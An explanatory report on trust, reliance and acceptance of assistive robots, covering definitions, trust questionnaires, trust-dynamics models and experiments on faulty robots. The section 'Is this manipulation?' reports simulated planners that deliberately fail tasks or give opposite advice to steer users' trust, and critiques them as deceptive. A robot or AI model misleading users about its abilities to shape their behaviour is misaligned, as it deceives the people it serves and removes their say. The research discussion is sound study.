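# Trust and acceptance in human-robot interaction: why people accept some assistive robots and reject others

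## Trust, reliability and acceptance: the terms and how they are measured

An assistive robot helps a person with daily life, care or therapy. Some do physical work, such as fetching a glass of water or carrying linen along a hospital corridor. Others, called socially assistive robots, help through talk, prompting or company. These robots are meant for older people, disabled people, patients and care staff, many of whom abandon the robot or refuse it from the start. Researchers in human-robot interaction, the field that studies how people and robots work and live together, have long tried to explain why.

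Whether a robot works does not explain very well why people accept or reject it. Staff on one hospital ward resented a delivery robot that staff on another ward accepted, and people in a staged fire followed a guide robot that had performed badly minutes earlier. Part of the difficulty in explaining such cases is that "trust" in everyday speech can mean an opinion, a feeling, a decision or a habit, and a person can have one of these without the others.

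### Six terms in one household

Suppose Maria is 82, lives alone and walks with a frame. Her robot has wheels, one arm and a voice. She can send it to fetch things from the kitchen, and it reminds her to drink water a few times a day.

A robot's *reliability* is how often it does a given task correctly under given conditions. If it brings the right object from the kitchen counter in 95 of 100 daytime attempts, its reliability at that task during the day is 95%. Its reliability at night or on a cluttered floor may be different. *Trustworthiness* includes every quality of the robot and its maker that would justify trust, such as reliability, whether the arm stops when it touches the user's hand, whether the company still repairs the robot, and who can see the pictures from its camera.

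*Trust* is Maria's willingness to depend on the robot when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. It hardly matters when the robot fetches a magazine, but it does matter when the robot fetches her heart tablets and she is too tired to go herself.

*Reliance* describes what she then does, whether she stays in her chair and leaves the task to the robot or gets up and takes it back. *Compliance* is doing what the robot asks or advises, in this case drinking the water. She may comply because she trusts the advice, out of politeness, or to make the prompting stop. *Acceptance* is her willingness to use the robot and, over time, her continued use of it. Maria could welcome the robot in October and stop using it by spring. She could also keep using a robot she doesn't much trust because the alternative is a two-hour wait for a carer.

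Researchers disagree about where trust sits in this sequence. The term "willingness" comes from a 1995 definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who wrote about trust between people in organisations. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review on which much later work draws, instead call trust an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. They borrow a chain from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Trust therefore comes before the intention to rely, and reliance comes last.

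Both definitions separate trust from the act of relying on a system. This separation matters more than the choice of definition, because people can trust a system and still not use it. Lee and See mention operators who trust a system and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on, and cases where engaging the system takes more effort than it saves. Maria may trust her robot completely and still fetch her own tea, because explaining which cup she wants takes longer. Self-confidence also matters. In one experiment Lee and See review, errors by a car navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a city they knew than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

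### Calibration: does trust match the machine?

The study of trust in robots inherited its central idea from research on autopilots, process plants and decision aids. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace it to 1987, when Muir published a model for calibrating people's trust in decision aids. Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, credits Muir with the ideal that later researchers adopted: a user's trust should correspond exactly to what the system can do. *Trust calibration* is the name both for that match and for the process of reaching it. *Overtrust* is more trust than the robot's performance justifies, and *undertrust* is less. (Lee and See call the latter distrust.)

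In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named the behaviours that go with bad calibration. *Misuse* is overreliance, where people stop checking a system that needs checking. *Disuse* is neglect of a system that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let a faulty navigation system take it off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

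False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, often because designers ignore how rare the event is. Suppose Maria's robot also watches for falls. It catches every fall and raises a false alarm on one day in fifty. If she falls twice a year, she and her daughter will get about seven false alarms for two real ones. The detector is right on 98% of days, but most of its alarms are false, so a family that switches it off has a real reason to do so.

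Lee and See add two requirements beyond a match between average trust and average performance. *Resolution* is how finely trust follows differences in capability. If a robot's reliability rises from 50% to 95% over several software updates but Maria's trust rises only from 70% to 75%, her resolution is poor. *Specificity* is whether trust is tied to the right task or conditions. It can be functional, so that she trusts the robot for one task but not another, or temporal, so that her trust drops when it gets too dark for the camera to see the counter.

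Specificity is particularly hard to achieve with a household robot, which does many tasks with one body. Suppose Maria's robot fetches an object correctly 95% of the time when she says where it is, but finds a missing object only 50% of the time. Based on her overall impression of the robot, she expects it to succeed about 75% of the time at either task. Her trust looks almost perfectly calibrated against the average success rate of 72.5%, but she undertrusts the fetching by 20 points and overtrusts the finding by 25.

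Evidence from process control suggests that people only partly separate their trust in a machine's different functions. In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996), operators supervised a simulated plant in which parts of the automation malfunctioned. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component in the same plant. A robot looks much more like one component than like a plant, so a person who sees it fail to find her glasses may well stop sending it for her tablets. This is an inference from pumps to robots, which Muir and Moray did not test. They also found that any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even one that did not affect the plant's performance. People could similarly lose trust in a robot arm that hesitates and then delivers the cup safely.

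Lee and See describe three kinds of information that help people match their trust to a machine's abilities. *Performance* is what the machine does and has done, *process* is how it works, and *purpose* is why somebody built it. Maria can observe the robot's performance herself. Information about process would tell her that the robot recognises objects by camera and therefore struggles in the dark, so she would know to trust it by day and not by night. Between people, purpose means goodwill. A machine has none, although it reflects its designers' intentions and people readily attribute motives to machines that talk.

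Maria can judge the robot's advice without following it, but to judge how well it fetches things she has to send it to fetch something. Lee and See suggest this as one reason why trust in a machine that carries out tasks may not fully recover after the machine improves. A person who has gone back to doing the job by hand no longer sees how the machine performs.

### When relying on a robot pays

Perfect calibration would still not tell Maria whether to use the robot. That depends on what she stands to gain and lose.

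Put the value of a successful fetch at 10, the cost of a failed one at 40 (the wrong tablets, say) and the value of not using the robot at 0. If the robot succeeds with probability *p*, relying on it is worth on average

10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) = 50*p* − 40.

This is above zero only when *p* exceeds 0.8, so relying is worthwhile when reliability is above 80%. More generally, if success gains *S*, failure loses *F* and the alternative is worth *A*, the reliability threshold is (*F* + *A*) / (*S* + *F*).

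Suppose the same stakes apply to both tasks of the two-task robot. At 95% reliability, each fetch is worth 7.5 on average, so Maria should use the robot for fetching. At 50%, each search is worth −15, so she should not use it for searching. But with her single trust level of 75%, she expects −2.5 from either task and leaves the robot idle. Her overtrust in the searching does no harm here, but because of her undertrust in the fetching she loses an average of 7.5 each time she could have used the robot to fetch something.

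Changing the stakes changes the answer, with no change in the robot:

| Situation | Success | Failure | Not using it | Reliability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart tablets, nobody else to fetch them | 10 | −40 | 0 | 80% |
| Heart tablets, but she checks the label first | 10 | −10 | 0 | 50% |
| A magazine | 10 | −5 | 0 | 33% |
| Heart tablets, for a neighbour who walks easily | 10 | −40 | 6 | 92% |

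The neighbour's case shows why someone might sensibly refuse a robot that works. The neighbour can know that a robot succeeds 90% of the time and still be right to decline it. Complying with an unreliable robot can also be sensible. If drinking a needless glass of water does 1 unit of harm and drinking a needed one does 10 units of good, following the robot's prompt is worthwhile whenever the robot is right more than about 9% of the time. The harms and benefits are very different in a fire, so obedience there needs a different explanation.

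Reliance is seldom all or nothing. Lee and See acknowledge this but treat it as a yes-or-no choice for simplicity. Someone who checks the label relies on the robot a little less, and the second row of the table shows that checking lowers the threshold considerably, though it takes some effort.

Mehrotra and colleagues found no agreed definition of "appropriate trust" and report that researchers often confuse it with appropriate reliance. In this report, trust is appropriate when it matches the robot, and reliance is appropriate when it also fits the stakes and the alternatives.

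### Models of acceptance

Research on acceptance began separately, in studies of office software. The technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis developed in the 1980s, explains use by two beliefs: that a system is useful and that it is easy to use. These beliefs shape people's intention to use the system, which leads to use. In 2003, Venkatesh and colleagues published its successor, the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT). It adds social influence (whether people who matter to the user think she should use the system) and practical support such as training and help. Neither model included trust as a core factor, but researchers added it later, for instance in the Almere model for older people and social robots. The original factors already explain a lot in Maria's case. She may trust the robot's arm entirely but stop using it because she doesn't find it useful or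 because her friends laugh at it.

With both models, researchers can be tempted to measure *intention to use* instead of use itself. Intention is a questionnaire answer about future use and can be collected in an afternoon, while use takes months to observe. A study that reports high acceptance after a twenty-minute demonstration has usually measured intention, and its participants have not yet had to charge the robot, move the rugs or wait while it turns round in the hall.

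### How researchers measure trust

Nobody can observe trust directly. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts the methods for measuring it into self-report, behaviour and physiology. Physiological methods, such as heart rate or brain recordings, usually need special equipment. Most of the evidence on assistive robots comes from questionnaires and behaviour. Some laboratory studies also have people give ratings continuously during a task.

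*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) describes how one of the best-known trust questionnaires was developed. Seven students of English and linguistics sorted words by their relation to trust, and 120 people then rated the resulting 96 words. Words rated high for trust tended to be rated low for distrust (correlations of about −0.95), so the researchers treated the two as opposite ends of one scale. Other participants compared 30 of the words in pairs, and the researchers used a cluster analysis of the results to produce 12 statements. Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 7. Five statements are negative, such as "I am wary of the system", and seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable".

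Jian and colleagues did not require participants to use a machine at any stage, so the scale's statements reflect what people think trust words mean. The statement that the system is reliable came from a cluster of words that included "love" and "friendship". Jian and colleagues called the scale a proposal and wrote that researchers should validate it by varying a system's quality and checking whether ratings and reliance changed together.

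Later questionnaires focus more directly on robots, but they do not all measure the same things. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two of them and described how they differ. The Trust Perception Scale-HRI has people estimate, for example, what percentage of the time the robot was reliable. The Trust in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration scale includes items on feelings during the encounter, such as unease at the way the robot moved. Maria could rate her robot as reliable 95% of the time on the first scale and still flinch whenever its arm swings towards her.

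| Questionnaire | Typical content | What it mostly captures |
|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues' checklist | Wariness, suspicion, harm, dependability, familiarity | A general impression of the system |
| Muir's items | Whether the machine does its job properly and behaves predictably | Judged competence and consistency |
| Trust Perception Scale-HRI | Percentage of the time the robot was reliable | An estimate of performance |
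| Trust in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration scale | Unease at the robot's movements | Feelings during the encounter |
| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust | Competence, reliability, benevolence | Separate scores for skill and goodwill |

Researchers adapt these scales freely. *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) uses Muir's questions to ask people about a "robot teammate", and *Intent-Handover* (2025), an experiment on robots that hand objects to people, takes three subscales from the Multi-Dimensional Measure. Many other researchers write their own questions. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (de Souza, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 articles on trust in robots. Nine used custom questions and seven used validated scales. Ten never defined trust. Two experiments that both report a fall in trust may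 therefore have measured different things. Researchers also disagree about what the standard scales measure, which the later discussion of surveys covers.

Questionnaires are also poorly suited to measuring calibration. A score of 5 out of 7 does not translate into a percentage of successful fetches, so researchers cannot tell from the score alone whether it is too high. The Trust Perception Scale-HRI comes closest to allowing this comparison because its answers are percentages. But an estimate of how often a robot succeeds is a belief about its reliability, which is different from Maria's willingness to rely on it for her evening tablets. Most questionnaires are also given after the interaction, so they depend on memory and reduce a varied half hour to one number.

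Researchers can also measure trust by observing whether people hand over a task, take it back, follow advice or check the result. This avoids the problem of questionnaire wording and is practical outside the laboratory, where repeated questionnaires are too intrusive, as *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* points out. However, a robot that nobody uses produces no reliance data, and the lack of use could equally be due to distrust, boredom or a flat battery.

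Behaviour is also ambiguous when there is plenty of it to observe. One person may rely on a robot because she thinks it is excellent and another because she has no choice, and *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* notes that the decision alone cannot distinguish them. Stated trust predicts behaviour much better in some experiments than in others. Muir and Moray found a strong correlation, with operators using the automation when they trusted it and doing the job by hand when they didn't. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes experiments that found otherwise. In one, people answered comprehension questions with a chatbot's help, and their stated trust differed substantially from their use of its answers. Muir and Moray's operators could switch freely between automatic and manual control, so their behaviour could probably reflect their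 trust more closely than behaviour in a care home can.

Some researchers track changes in trust through **continuous ratings**, which people give during the task, for example by moving a handheld control, a method listed in *Trust in automated vehicles*. A less continuous version repeats a short questionnaire at intervals. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) used a 14-item form of the Trust Perception Scale-HRI that suits this approach. Ratings taken during the task can show that trust dropped just after the robot let go of a cup, which a questionnaire at the end would not show clearly. They also provide data for mathematical models of how trust changes.

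Having to keep reporting her trust gives a person a second task. It keeps her thinking about trust, and she may watch the robot more closely than she would at home. A continuous trust rating also doesn't show why trust fell. Maria might have lost faith in the robot's grip, its vision or its maker. The method is poorly suited to studies that last for weeks in someone's home, where researchers have to make do with interviews, occasional questionnaires and a log of when the robot moved.

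## A robot whose reliability changes mid-task: how trust rises and falls

A robot that fetches objects well in the morning may fail in the afternoon because the light has changed or somebody has moved a chair. The person using it has to notice the change, judge whether it is more than bad luck, and take over if it is. To study this, researchers built robots whose reliability drops at planned times, and later wrote equations to predict how a person's trust will change.

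### Supervising a robot that starts to fail

Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, had people drive a real mobile robot through a slalom course. Drivers could let the robot steer or switch to a shared mode and do part of the steering by hand. They also had a second task to do while driving, and the workload was heavy enough that they needed the autonomous mode to finish in time. The robot's steering became unreliable near the start of some runs and in the middle or towards the end of others, always at places the researchers had chosen in advance. After each wrong turn, an audio message gave the number of wrong turns so far and the penalty for them. Drivers filled in Jian and colleagues' trust checklist at the end of each run.

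The drops in reliability changed people's trust, how often and when they switched modes, and how well they thought they had done. In a regression on robot, personal and scenario factors, Desai and colleagues found that trust followed the drivers' own actions more closely than the robot's performance. A driver's trust in the robot could fall because she steered badly, so watching a robot for long enough may not bring trust to the right level.

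Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues (2012), in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, searched the same data for signs of lost trust that a robot could detect without a questionnaire. Of the 400 switches between modes in runs where the robot's reliability dropped, only 39 followed a warning about a wrong turn, so a robot that monitored only reactions to its warnings would miss about nine in ten switches. Among the drivers who did react to warnings, those who let more warnings pass before switching reported lower trust (a correlation of −0.40) but relied on the robot more, spending more of the run in autonomous mode (0.42).

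Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people who face repeated failures cannot tell the robot's mistakes from their own and settle for the easier way of driving. A simpler explanation is the workload, since taking over the steering meant neglecting the second task. Part of the correlation probably also arises because a driver who leaves the robot in charge experiences more of its wrong turns.

### Early failures and late ones

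People remember the beginning and end of a run more than the middle, so Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) measured trust while people were driving a robot, in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*. Yanco, one of the researchers, describes the set-up in the talk *Designing Robots for Humans*. Twelve people drove the robot without a display of its confidence, and sixteen drove with one. They had to follow the correct path, avoid hitting things and finish quickly while placing a camera and reporting their trust, and their pay depended on how well they did.

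The researchers summarised trust in each run as the area under the curve of trust plotted against time. This area was smaller when reliability dropped early in the run than when it dropped in the middle or at the end.

Some of that difference may come from averaging trust over the whole run. Suppose a driver's trust starts at 8 out of 10 in a ten-minute run, falls to 5 when the robot fails, and stays there. If the failure comes after two minutes, her average trust is 5.6. If it comes after eight minutes, the average is 7.4. Her trust falls by the same amount both times, but after the early failure it stays low for more of the run. A low average after an early failure therefore shows that trust did not recover quickly, but does not by itself show that the first fall was steeper.

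Other evidence suggests that early errors do cause more harm. *A matter of consequences*, a set of studies of robot errors, found that errors had a greater impact early in the interaction and when their consequences were severe. The set included six people who met a physical robot repeatedly over three weeks, and few other studies have followed the same people for that long.

The drivers' behavior is harder to interpret than their reports. They switched modes most often when reliability dropped in the middle of a run (181 times, against 125 for early drops and 94 for late ones). They also took twice as long to leave autonomous mode after a middle drop as after an early one. But when Kaniarasu and colleagues looked only at switches that followed a warning, drivers were slowest to react when the drop came near the start. The early-drop runs had only eleven such switches, so this reversal could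 easily be due to chance. It could also mean that new users blamed the first few wrong turns on their own inexperience.

*Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) reports that people who watched a simulated robot in virtual reality also judged its reliability before they had enough evidence. Even ten tasks may be too few to show whether a robot has become less reliable. A robot that is still 90% reliable will fail three or more times in ten tasks about 7% of the time by chance, while one that has dropped to 70% will fail at most once about 15% of the time. Someone who sends a robot to the kitchen four times a day would need several days to tell the two apart, and is likely to form a view sooner.

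### Showing the robot's confidence

If people cannot easily see that a robot has become less reliable, the robot could show them. In the 2013 experiment, sixteen of the drivers had a display showing how confident the robot was in its own steering. The display used inherently meaningful symbols for eight of them and arbitrary symbols for the other eight.

Yanco reports that the feedback display did not affect people's trust in the robot. It improved how people divided control between themselves and the robot, but it also raised their workload and made them switch modes more often. Yanco advises showing such feedback only when the robot is failing.

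The display helped people use the robot better without changing how much they trusted it. A driver whose overall trust is 6 out of 10 still has to decide, at each bend, whether the robot is in one of its unreliable stretches, and the display helped with that decision. In Lee and See's terms, it probably improved the temporal specificity of people's reliance, meaning how closely their reliance followed changes in the robot's reliability, rather than their general opinion of the robot.

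The evidence is thin, though. The drivers with a display had a mean age of 22 and those without had a mean age of 37, so age could have hidden or produced a difference between the groups, which were also too small to detect a modest effect on trust. The project's summary on Grantome, a website that lists research grants, instead reports that status feedback can improve trust, but it also reports the same increase in workload. According to that summary, people trusted the robot more when they were less aware of its situation, so high trust can come from not having seen the failures.

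### A model that counts successes and failures

Experiments like these show whether trust rises or falls. A model that predicts by how much would let a robot estimate its user's trust without interrupting her. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) built such a model on three findings from earlier research: current trust depends on trust a moment earlier, failures usually affect trust more than successes do, and trust stabilizes with experience.

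Their model describes a person's trust by a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*. One can think of *a* as the person's stock of good experience with the robot and *b* as her stock of bad experience. The predicted trust is the average of the curve:

trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

Each success adds a fixed weight to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed weight to *b*. The starting values of *a* and *b* represent what a person expected before the robot did anything. The two weights and two starting values differ from person to person.

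Suppose Maria starts with *a* = 6 and *b* = 4, and weights each success by 1 and each failure by 3.

| What happens | *a* | *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| One success | 7 | 4 | 0.64 |
| One failure instead | 6 | 7 | 0.46 |
| That failure, then four successes | 10 | 7 | 0.59 |
| That failure, then five successes | 11 | 7 | 0.61 |

One success raises the user's trust by 4 points, and one failure lowers it by 14. After the failure, the robot needs five successes in a row to raise her trust above its starting level.

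Now let the robot carry on at 90% reliability for months. In every ten tasks, nine successes add 9 to *a* and one failure adds 3 to *b*. The starting values matter less and less, and her trust approaches 9 / (9 + 3) = 0.75. In general, for reliability *r*, success weight *s* and failure weight *f*, trust settles at

*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

This equals *r* only when the two weights are the same, or when the robot always succeeds or always fails. Maria's undertrust is therefore permanent, and more experience only makes her more confident in her estimate of 0.75. For her trust to reach 0.90, the robot would have to succeed more than 96% of the time.

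In the earlier example of the heart tablets, relying on the robot was worthwhile above 80% reliability. If Maria decides by her trust, she will leave the tablets to the robot only once it is about 92% reliable, so she won't use a 90% reliable robot that would have helped her. This reading treats a trust of 0.75 as a 75% chance of success, although people in the experiment Guo and Yang used rated trust and perceived reliability separately.

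The model also explains part of the difference between early and late failures. A failure at the start lowers Maria's trust by 14 points. After 100 tasks at 90% reliability, she has *a* = 96 and *b* = 34, and the next failure lowers her trust by less than 2 points. However, *a* and *b* are running totals, so the order of events doesn't affect her final trust. If the model is right, people will have the same trust when they fill in the final questionnaire whether ten failures came at the start of a run or at the end, and only ratings taken during the run will differ.

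### How well the model predicts people

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people, with an average age of 24, who had done a simulated surveillance task with four drones. An automatic detector, correct 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, indicated whether the drones' pictures showed a threat, and the participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For each person, Guo and Yang fitted the model to the other 38, gave it that person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that, and used it to predict the rest.

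The Beta model's typical error was 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had larger errors, 0.101 and 0.139, but Guo and Yang had to limit both to the robot's record of successes and failures. One of them normally also uses the person's behaviour, so the test did not show its best performance. The Beta model's error fell to 0.059 with a rating every second trial and rose to 0.085 with one every 25 trials. A home robot that stopped asking its user about trust after the first week would presumably do worse still.

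The average hides three kinds of people. Most were what Guo and Yang call *Bayesian decision makers*, whose trust moved with the detector's performance and then steadied, as the model predicts. The trust of *oscillators* swung widely throughout. *Disbelievers* reported very low trust from start to finish, four of them on almost every trial. (The labels are partly circular, because Guo and Yang sorted people by how badly the model predicted them. A Bayesian decision maker is by construction someone whom the model fits.)

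The model does not explain the disbelievers well. It predicts that someone with very low trust will respond more to a success than to a failure. With *a* = 2, *b* = 8 and Maria's weights, a success adds 7 points and a failure subtracts 5. Yet disbelievers watched dozens of successes and their trust barely changed.

The same three types appeared in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022), where disbelievers had lower expectations of automation than the others, and oscillators were more frustrated than Bayesian decision makers. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) found the same types among 130 people who worked with a much less accurate detector, correct on 62% to 70% of trials. Disbelievers tended to score high on neuroticism and expect little of the technology, and they were the least likely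 to follow the detector without checking. Chung and Yang could predict a person's type from seven personal characteristics 70% of the time.

In the 62% condition, the detector raised 44 alarms in 100 trials, and 36 of them were false. Someone who disbelieved the alarms was right about four times in five, so their disbelief should not be treated as a personality defect. The all-clear was correct 54 times out of 56, so it was sensible to doubt the alarms and believe the all-clears. A single trust rating cannot record that difference.

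Not everyone loses more trust after a failure than they gain after a success, though Guo and Yang found that most of their participants did. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) fitted a different model to data from 51 people supervising an autonomous robot and classified 59% of them as ambivalent about performance, 33% as pessimistic and 8% as optimistic. It found both symmetric and asymmetric responses to good and bad performance. The Beta model predicts that the trust of a person who weights success and failure equally will eventually match the robot's reliability, so Maria's permanent undertrust describes only one kind of user.

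The largest gap in the evidence is how trust responds when a robot's reliability changes, which is the question this line of research began with. Guo and Yang assume that reliability stays constant, and in their data it did. If Maria's robot drops to 50% reliability after its first 100 tasks, their model predicts that her trust will fall slowly from 0.74, reaching 0.50 only after another 62 tasks. She would have undertrusted the robot while it worked well, then overtrusted it for weeks after its reliability dropped. If the robot instead became perfect, her trust would take 210 straight successes to reach 0.90. Real people probably notice a change sooner and discount the old evidence, and the virtual-reality study suggests that they may do so too soon. Guo and Yang name robots that learn as a case for further work.

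Models that haven't been checked against people can also disagree widely. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Kalluri (2026) simulated teams in which the human members were also software. The unreliable robot, which succeeded at 33% of its tasks, ended with the highest trust of any scenario, 73.2, while the most productive scenario had the lowest, 38.2. Kalluri attributes the weak effect of failures to repair mechanisms that restored trust after each one. With Maria's weights, the Beta model would put trust in the same robot at about 0.14. Only an experiment with people could show which forecast is more accurate, and the result may depend on how much the robot does to repair trust, such as apologising.

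### Robots that plan around trust

A robot can use an estimate of its user's trust to decide what to do next. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) presents a planning program that does this. The program treats trust as a hidden quantity with seven possible levels and keeps a probability for each. It raises the probability of low trust when the person stops the robot, and of high trust when she lets it continue. It then picks the sequence of actions with the best expected total reward, allowing for how each action will change her trust and therefore her later behaviour. This kind of planning is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

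The task was to clear a table of three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the robot arm reached for something, the person could let it go ahead or pick the object up herself. The points depended on the result:

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person takes over | Reliability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | Any |
| Can of fish | 2 | −4 | 0 | 67% |
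| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | 75% |

The last column follows from the earlier threshold formula. A person loses nothing by letting an unknown robot try to move a bottle, but she should let it handle the glass only if she thinks it has at least a 75% chance of succeeding.

Chen and colleagues showed videos of the robot to 222 people online and had them answer Muir's questions about trust after each object. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it fell further when it had been high. When people took over, trust stayed level or slipped a little. This fits Lee and See's point that a person who does the job herself learns nothing new about the machine.

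The main experiment compared two robots that always succeeded. One did not account for trust and started with the most valuable object, the glass. The other used the planner, took the bottles first and left the glass until last. Among 201 people online, those with the planning robot stopped it 54% less often at the can and 31% less often at the glass than those with the other robot. Among 20 people with a real arm in the laboratory, nobody stopped the planning robot at the can, and people stopped it 71% less often at the glass. In both settings, people scored significantly more points with the planning robot.

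Average trust over the task hardly differed between the two robots, but the planner benefited because people trusted it enough by the time it reached for the glass. It may not have needed a model of trust to achieve this, since a fixed rule of starting with the unbreakable objects would have produced much the same order. The model would matter more if some users were ready to let the robot handle the glass at once and others were not.

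Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 papers from 2013 to 2023 for *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*. They note that researchers have seldom used models of human trust to guide what a robot does, though this has begun to change. They also argue that models need to include social signals and trust repair as well as performance.

Recent work has mostly focused on estimating trust, which the planner depends on. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) inferred trust from whether people sent a delivery robot out on its own, which they did more often when their trust was high. The estimates tracked people's own ratings, and the model also covers the effect of explanations and denials after a failure. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) trained a program to predict,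 from people's behaviour around a robot, which of its movements they would prefer on grounds of trust. A robot could then adjust its speed, its distance from the person and its height relative to her head without asking her. Trust in a robot's movements is narrower than trust that it will bring the right tablets, but such a program might detect Maria flinching at the robot's arm.

### Is this manipulation?

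Chen and colleagues also simulated a robot that was bad at part of its job. They gave the arm a 90% chance of dropping the glass, so the best outcome was for the person to step in. They let the robot fail on purpose, and they cut the reward for a bottle from 1 to 0.3 so that dropping one lost little. The planner began with the can to test the person's trust. If the simulated person let the robot continue, her trust was probably too high, so the robot deliberately dropped the bottles before reaching for the glass, by which point she was likely to stop it. If she intervened at the can, the robot skipped the deliberate failures.

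Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged −1.36 points, against −1.65 for a policy that tried to make trust as high as possible. This is a good argument against building robots to maximise trust. But the policy is also uncomfortable, because the robot gains its 0.29-point advantage by misleading its user about what it can do. No human participants interacted with the bottle-dropping robot, so nobody knows whether people would respond as simulated, or how they would feel about it afterwards.

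The planner can be defended on the grounds that it moves trust towards what the robot can really do and spares the person a broken glass. Chen and colleagues add that their arm could not speak, so it had no other way to warn her. Choosing actions for their effect on trust is not always deceptive. A robot that starts with the bottles because it handles them well gives its user true evidence, even if it chose the order with her in mind, whereas one that drops a bottle it could have carried gives her false evidence. The drop makes her wary about the glass, as she should be, but also about the bottles, which the robot can handle. This happens because the model has only one level of trust for everything the robot does, a limitation that Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

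The arm's inability to speak is also a weak general excuse for giving no warning, since a light could come on when it reached for the glass. The light would warn her honestly and leave her trust in the arm's bottle-carrying intact. Desai's drivers made better use of their robot with a similar display, though it increased their workload somewhat.

A different model of the user can lead the planner to give deliberately bad advice. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that scouts buildings for threats and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear. They assumed that a person with little trust tends to do the opposite of what the robot recommends. If her trust is 0.2, she wears the gear 20% of the time when advised to wear it and 80% of the time when advised to leave it off. The planner therefore recommended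 the opposite of the action it was meant to bring about. The bad advice also kept her trust low, so the tactic kept working. Guo and colleagues call this manipulative and warn that it could lead people to abandon the robot.

Their remedy is to give the planner a bonus whenever an action gains the person's trust, large at first and smaller as the mission goes on. In simulation, this produced a robot that built trust without giving up much performance. It worked because the simulated person gains trust only when the advice turns out to be correct. Outside the simulation, a robot can also gain trust by sticking to easy jobs or sounding confident, and the bonus would reward those equally. Rewarding the planner for how closely trust matches reliability would serve the user better, but the robot would then need an accurate estimate of its own reliability.

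Neither remedy gives Maria a say in how the robot influences her trust. The designer writes the reward, and *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* anticipates robots that will guide a supervisor's trust towards an "appropriate equilibrium", which somebody other than the supervisor will have to define. Telling Maria that her robot sometimes drops things on purpose would help, but it would also break the method, because Chen and colleagues assume that people do not expect the robot to deceive them. Once she knows, she can't judge from a dropped bottle whether to save the glass.

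## A home robot that makes mistakes: what people say and what they do

In most of those experiments, people had to decide whether to let a robot do something. A home robot also asks people to do things, such as drink water, take a tablet or move a chair out of its way. People may do what a robot asks without thinking well of it, and the best-known experiment on this question used a robot that had just made a poor impression.

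### Lunch at a friend's house

For *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) ran an experiment in the Robot House, a realistic home that the University of Hertfordshire uses for research. The 40 participants, aged 19 to 60, came one at a time, supposedly to make lunch with a friend. The friend was out, so they dealt with the friend's robot assistant instead.

The robot began by showing how well it worked. In the correct mode, it did what the participant selected and drove smoothly to where it was going. In the faulty mode, it got a selection wrong and sometimes drove off in the wrong direction. It then made the same four requests of everyone:

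1. Throw away a pile of unopened letters from the dining table.
2. Pour orange juice into a plant.
3. Pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe.
4. Log in to the friend's account with a password that the robot supplied.

People who met the faulty robot rated it as significantly less reliable and less trustworthy, but they complied about as often as the others. The University of Hertfordshire press release *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* gives overall compliance as 89.4% of participants. That percentage doesn't match any whole number of the 40 participants, but it does match 143 of 160 requests. If that is where the figure comes from, at least five people refused a total of 17 requests.

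The kind of request mattered more than the robot's faults. People were less willing to do things they could not undo, such as pouring orange juice into soil, than things they could, such as putting letters in a bin. This fits the reliability threshold described earlier, which is lower when a mistake is easy to reverse.

Seventeen refusals are too few to show that the faults made no difference to compliance. Suppose the two groups were the same size, and eleven people refused the faulty robot while six refused the correct one. The faulty robot would have received nearly twice as many refusals, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The experiment does show that most people will comply with a robot they have just watched fail.

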